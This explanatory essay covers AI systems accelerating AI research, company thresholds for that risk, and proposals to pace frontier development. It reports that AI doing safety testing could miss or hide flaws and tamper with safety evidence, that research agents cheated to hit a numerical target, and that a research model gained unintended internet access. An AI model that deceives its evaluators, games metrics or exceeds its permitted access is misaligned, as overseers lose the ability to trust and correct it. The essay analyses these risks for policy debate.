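An AI that does AI research helps build its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of later models and the evidence about whether those models are safe. The damage could also be accidental. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which today's rare misbehaviour grows more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control.

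Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and that later generations inherit. The chance of such a flaw after a year is 5% with one generation a year and 26% with six.

Repeated testing makes a flaw less likely to persist. If the tests have an even chance of exposing a flaw in each generation, the flaw has less than a 2% chance of surviving six rounds. But this assumes that the tests fail independently. An AI that designs the tests could miss the same flaw every time, or hide it. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that, once AI does much of the risk assessment, developers consider carefully whether it has tampered with the evidence.

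The case for safety depends mostly on what models can't yet do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Limited abilities are an uncomfortable basis for safety, because an intelligence explosion would remove those limits first.

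### Attackers, defenders and decisive leads

AI could also give people dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared a defence. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in cyber defence has since moved from finding flaws to fixing them. An attacker can exploit a flaw at once, before defenders have written a fix and got everyone to install it.

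A developer can break this chain by holding a model back while defenders use it. That works until a rival releases an equally capable model or somebody steals the weights. Faster progress also leaves less time before the next, more dangerous model. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks.

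A third danger is that a small lead could become decisive. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival speeds up too, the leader has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues fear that such a lead could erode checks and balances within and between states and companies. Even the prospect of such a lead could start a war, if a government decided to act before its rival became too strong.

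But the leader in software would still have to build weapons, break into systems or win people over to gain military or political power, and some of that takes time. Rivals could also catch up by stealing the model. Such theft would weaken defences against terrorists but could stop one company from dominating, so tighter security involves a trade-off. Anthropic's policy also recommends internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

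### Whether safety research would keep up

Automated researchers could also work on safety. Wen and colleagues' agents have already far outperformed two people on a safety problem. Anthropic thinks future models might discover alignment methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they find none.

Speeding up safety research as much as other research may not be enough, because some of the work depends on people. Suppose it takes 12 months to make a new model safe. If AI does ten months of that work ten times as fast and people still need two months for the rest, the total falls to three months. That is fast enough if the next model takes four months to build, but not if it takes six weeks.

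The balance also depends on how well people can score safety work. Wen and colleagues' agents had a numerical target but still cheated to reach it. No test can reliably show whether a very capable model would betray its developers, and METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. For now, capabilities research probably gains more from automation than safety research does, because more of it has clear measures of success. Companies could offset this by giving safety a larger share of their chips and automated researchers.

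In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that this would be enough. He calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous" and does not think they are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help.

### What Chan and colleagues propose

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, argue in their September 2026 paper that an explosion could quickly produce superintelligent systems, which could bring major advances in science and industry. Such systems could also arrive before society had prepared for AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks or the loss of many jobs, and after people could no longer follow how the research was going. The paper makes three groups of proposals.

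1. Governments should find out how far automation has gone. They could place auditors inside the leading companies and require figures on the pace of progress, the division of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions.
2. They should develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, isolated computer networks for AI research, and the power to shut down dangerous experiments. Countries could share reports of incidents, clarify how deterrence would apply, and agree to slow down together if necessary.
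3. They should prepare society for the effects. AI systems should follow the law, and citizens and branches of government should be able to detect and contest their unlawful use. Governments also need emergency plans for attacks, job losses, international crises and loss of control.

The first group is the easiest to justify because the information would be useful whether or not an explosion followed. The second group requires much more, because a government can't enforce a limit on the speed of AI progress without an agreed way to measure it.

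### How companies define the danger point

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes a serious risk. Anthropic's threshold is met under either of two conditions. The first is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. For this second condition, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

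Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at twice the rate it would grow 81-fold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to this overall rate, not to each researcher producing twice as much.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar ideas but set their thresholds at different points. The table compares Anthropic's threshold with the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

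| Company | Pace of progress | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Work as a superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI | Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

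A doubling that meets Anthropic's condition would fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number for the pace, which leaves more to its judgement. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic had a comparable rule but dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

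Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including sabotage by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue certain goals once the company reaches the threshold, which is much weaker than a promise to stop.

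### Anthropic meets its threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure than in the public one that the acceleration was below twofold. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below twofold and more likely too high than too low, but it considered an acceleration above twofold plausible.

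METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. With one indicator at 1.97, small choices in the analysis could determine whether the models were judged to have crossed it. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it would not mean that a catastrophe was close.

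Anthropic's position then changed within days. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 5 November, METR published its assessment, and Cotra concluded from it that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a further filing that it had met the threshold.

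Anthropic cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than observations of current ones. This fits a statement from the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Acting on expectations makes sense because a benchmark can show an acceleration only after the research has happened. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted METR's account of its forecasts, so outsiders can't judge how good the forecast is.

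### Measures to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks could catch up. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, Demis Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

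On 30 November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced several measures. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

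Amodei wants legislation to go further. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would target the feedback loop directly by stopping companies from immediately using a much more capable model to improve the next. A company could evade it by making many small improvements, unless the rule covered those as well.

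Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would buy. All are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027, for every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

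The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods. A waiting period delays every round of the loop, so its effects add up. The group's model did not predict the acceleration that METR found, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the difference between the two kinds of measure is probably real.

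In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. It also requires safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

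On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Raising a limit would require evidence of adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens.

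Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious problem for a speed limit because much of the progress in reasoning models has come from reinforcement learning.

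### Objections to pacing

Some critics think these measures are far too weak. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing its lead. He would also rather limit the compute companies may use for AI research than block models that become more capable without becoming safer, as Amodei proposes.

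Others doubt that AI companies can restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf points out that banks obey regulators because governments can punish banks that don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. The November delay shows that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage, but a company with that business plan has a strong reason to keep the disadvantage small.

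Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. For a joint pause to be credible, companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to check one another's compliance, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Arms-control treaties show that such checks are possible, but theirs took decades to develop.

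The harm from waiting is harder to estimate. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI research would have slowed down anyway, a long pause would delay medical advances when there was no explosion to prevent. A six-week delay risks little either way, but the case for a delay of years depends heavily on how likely an explosion is.
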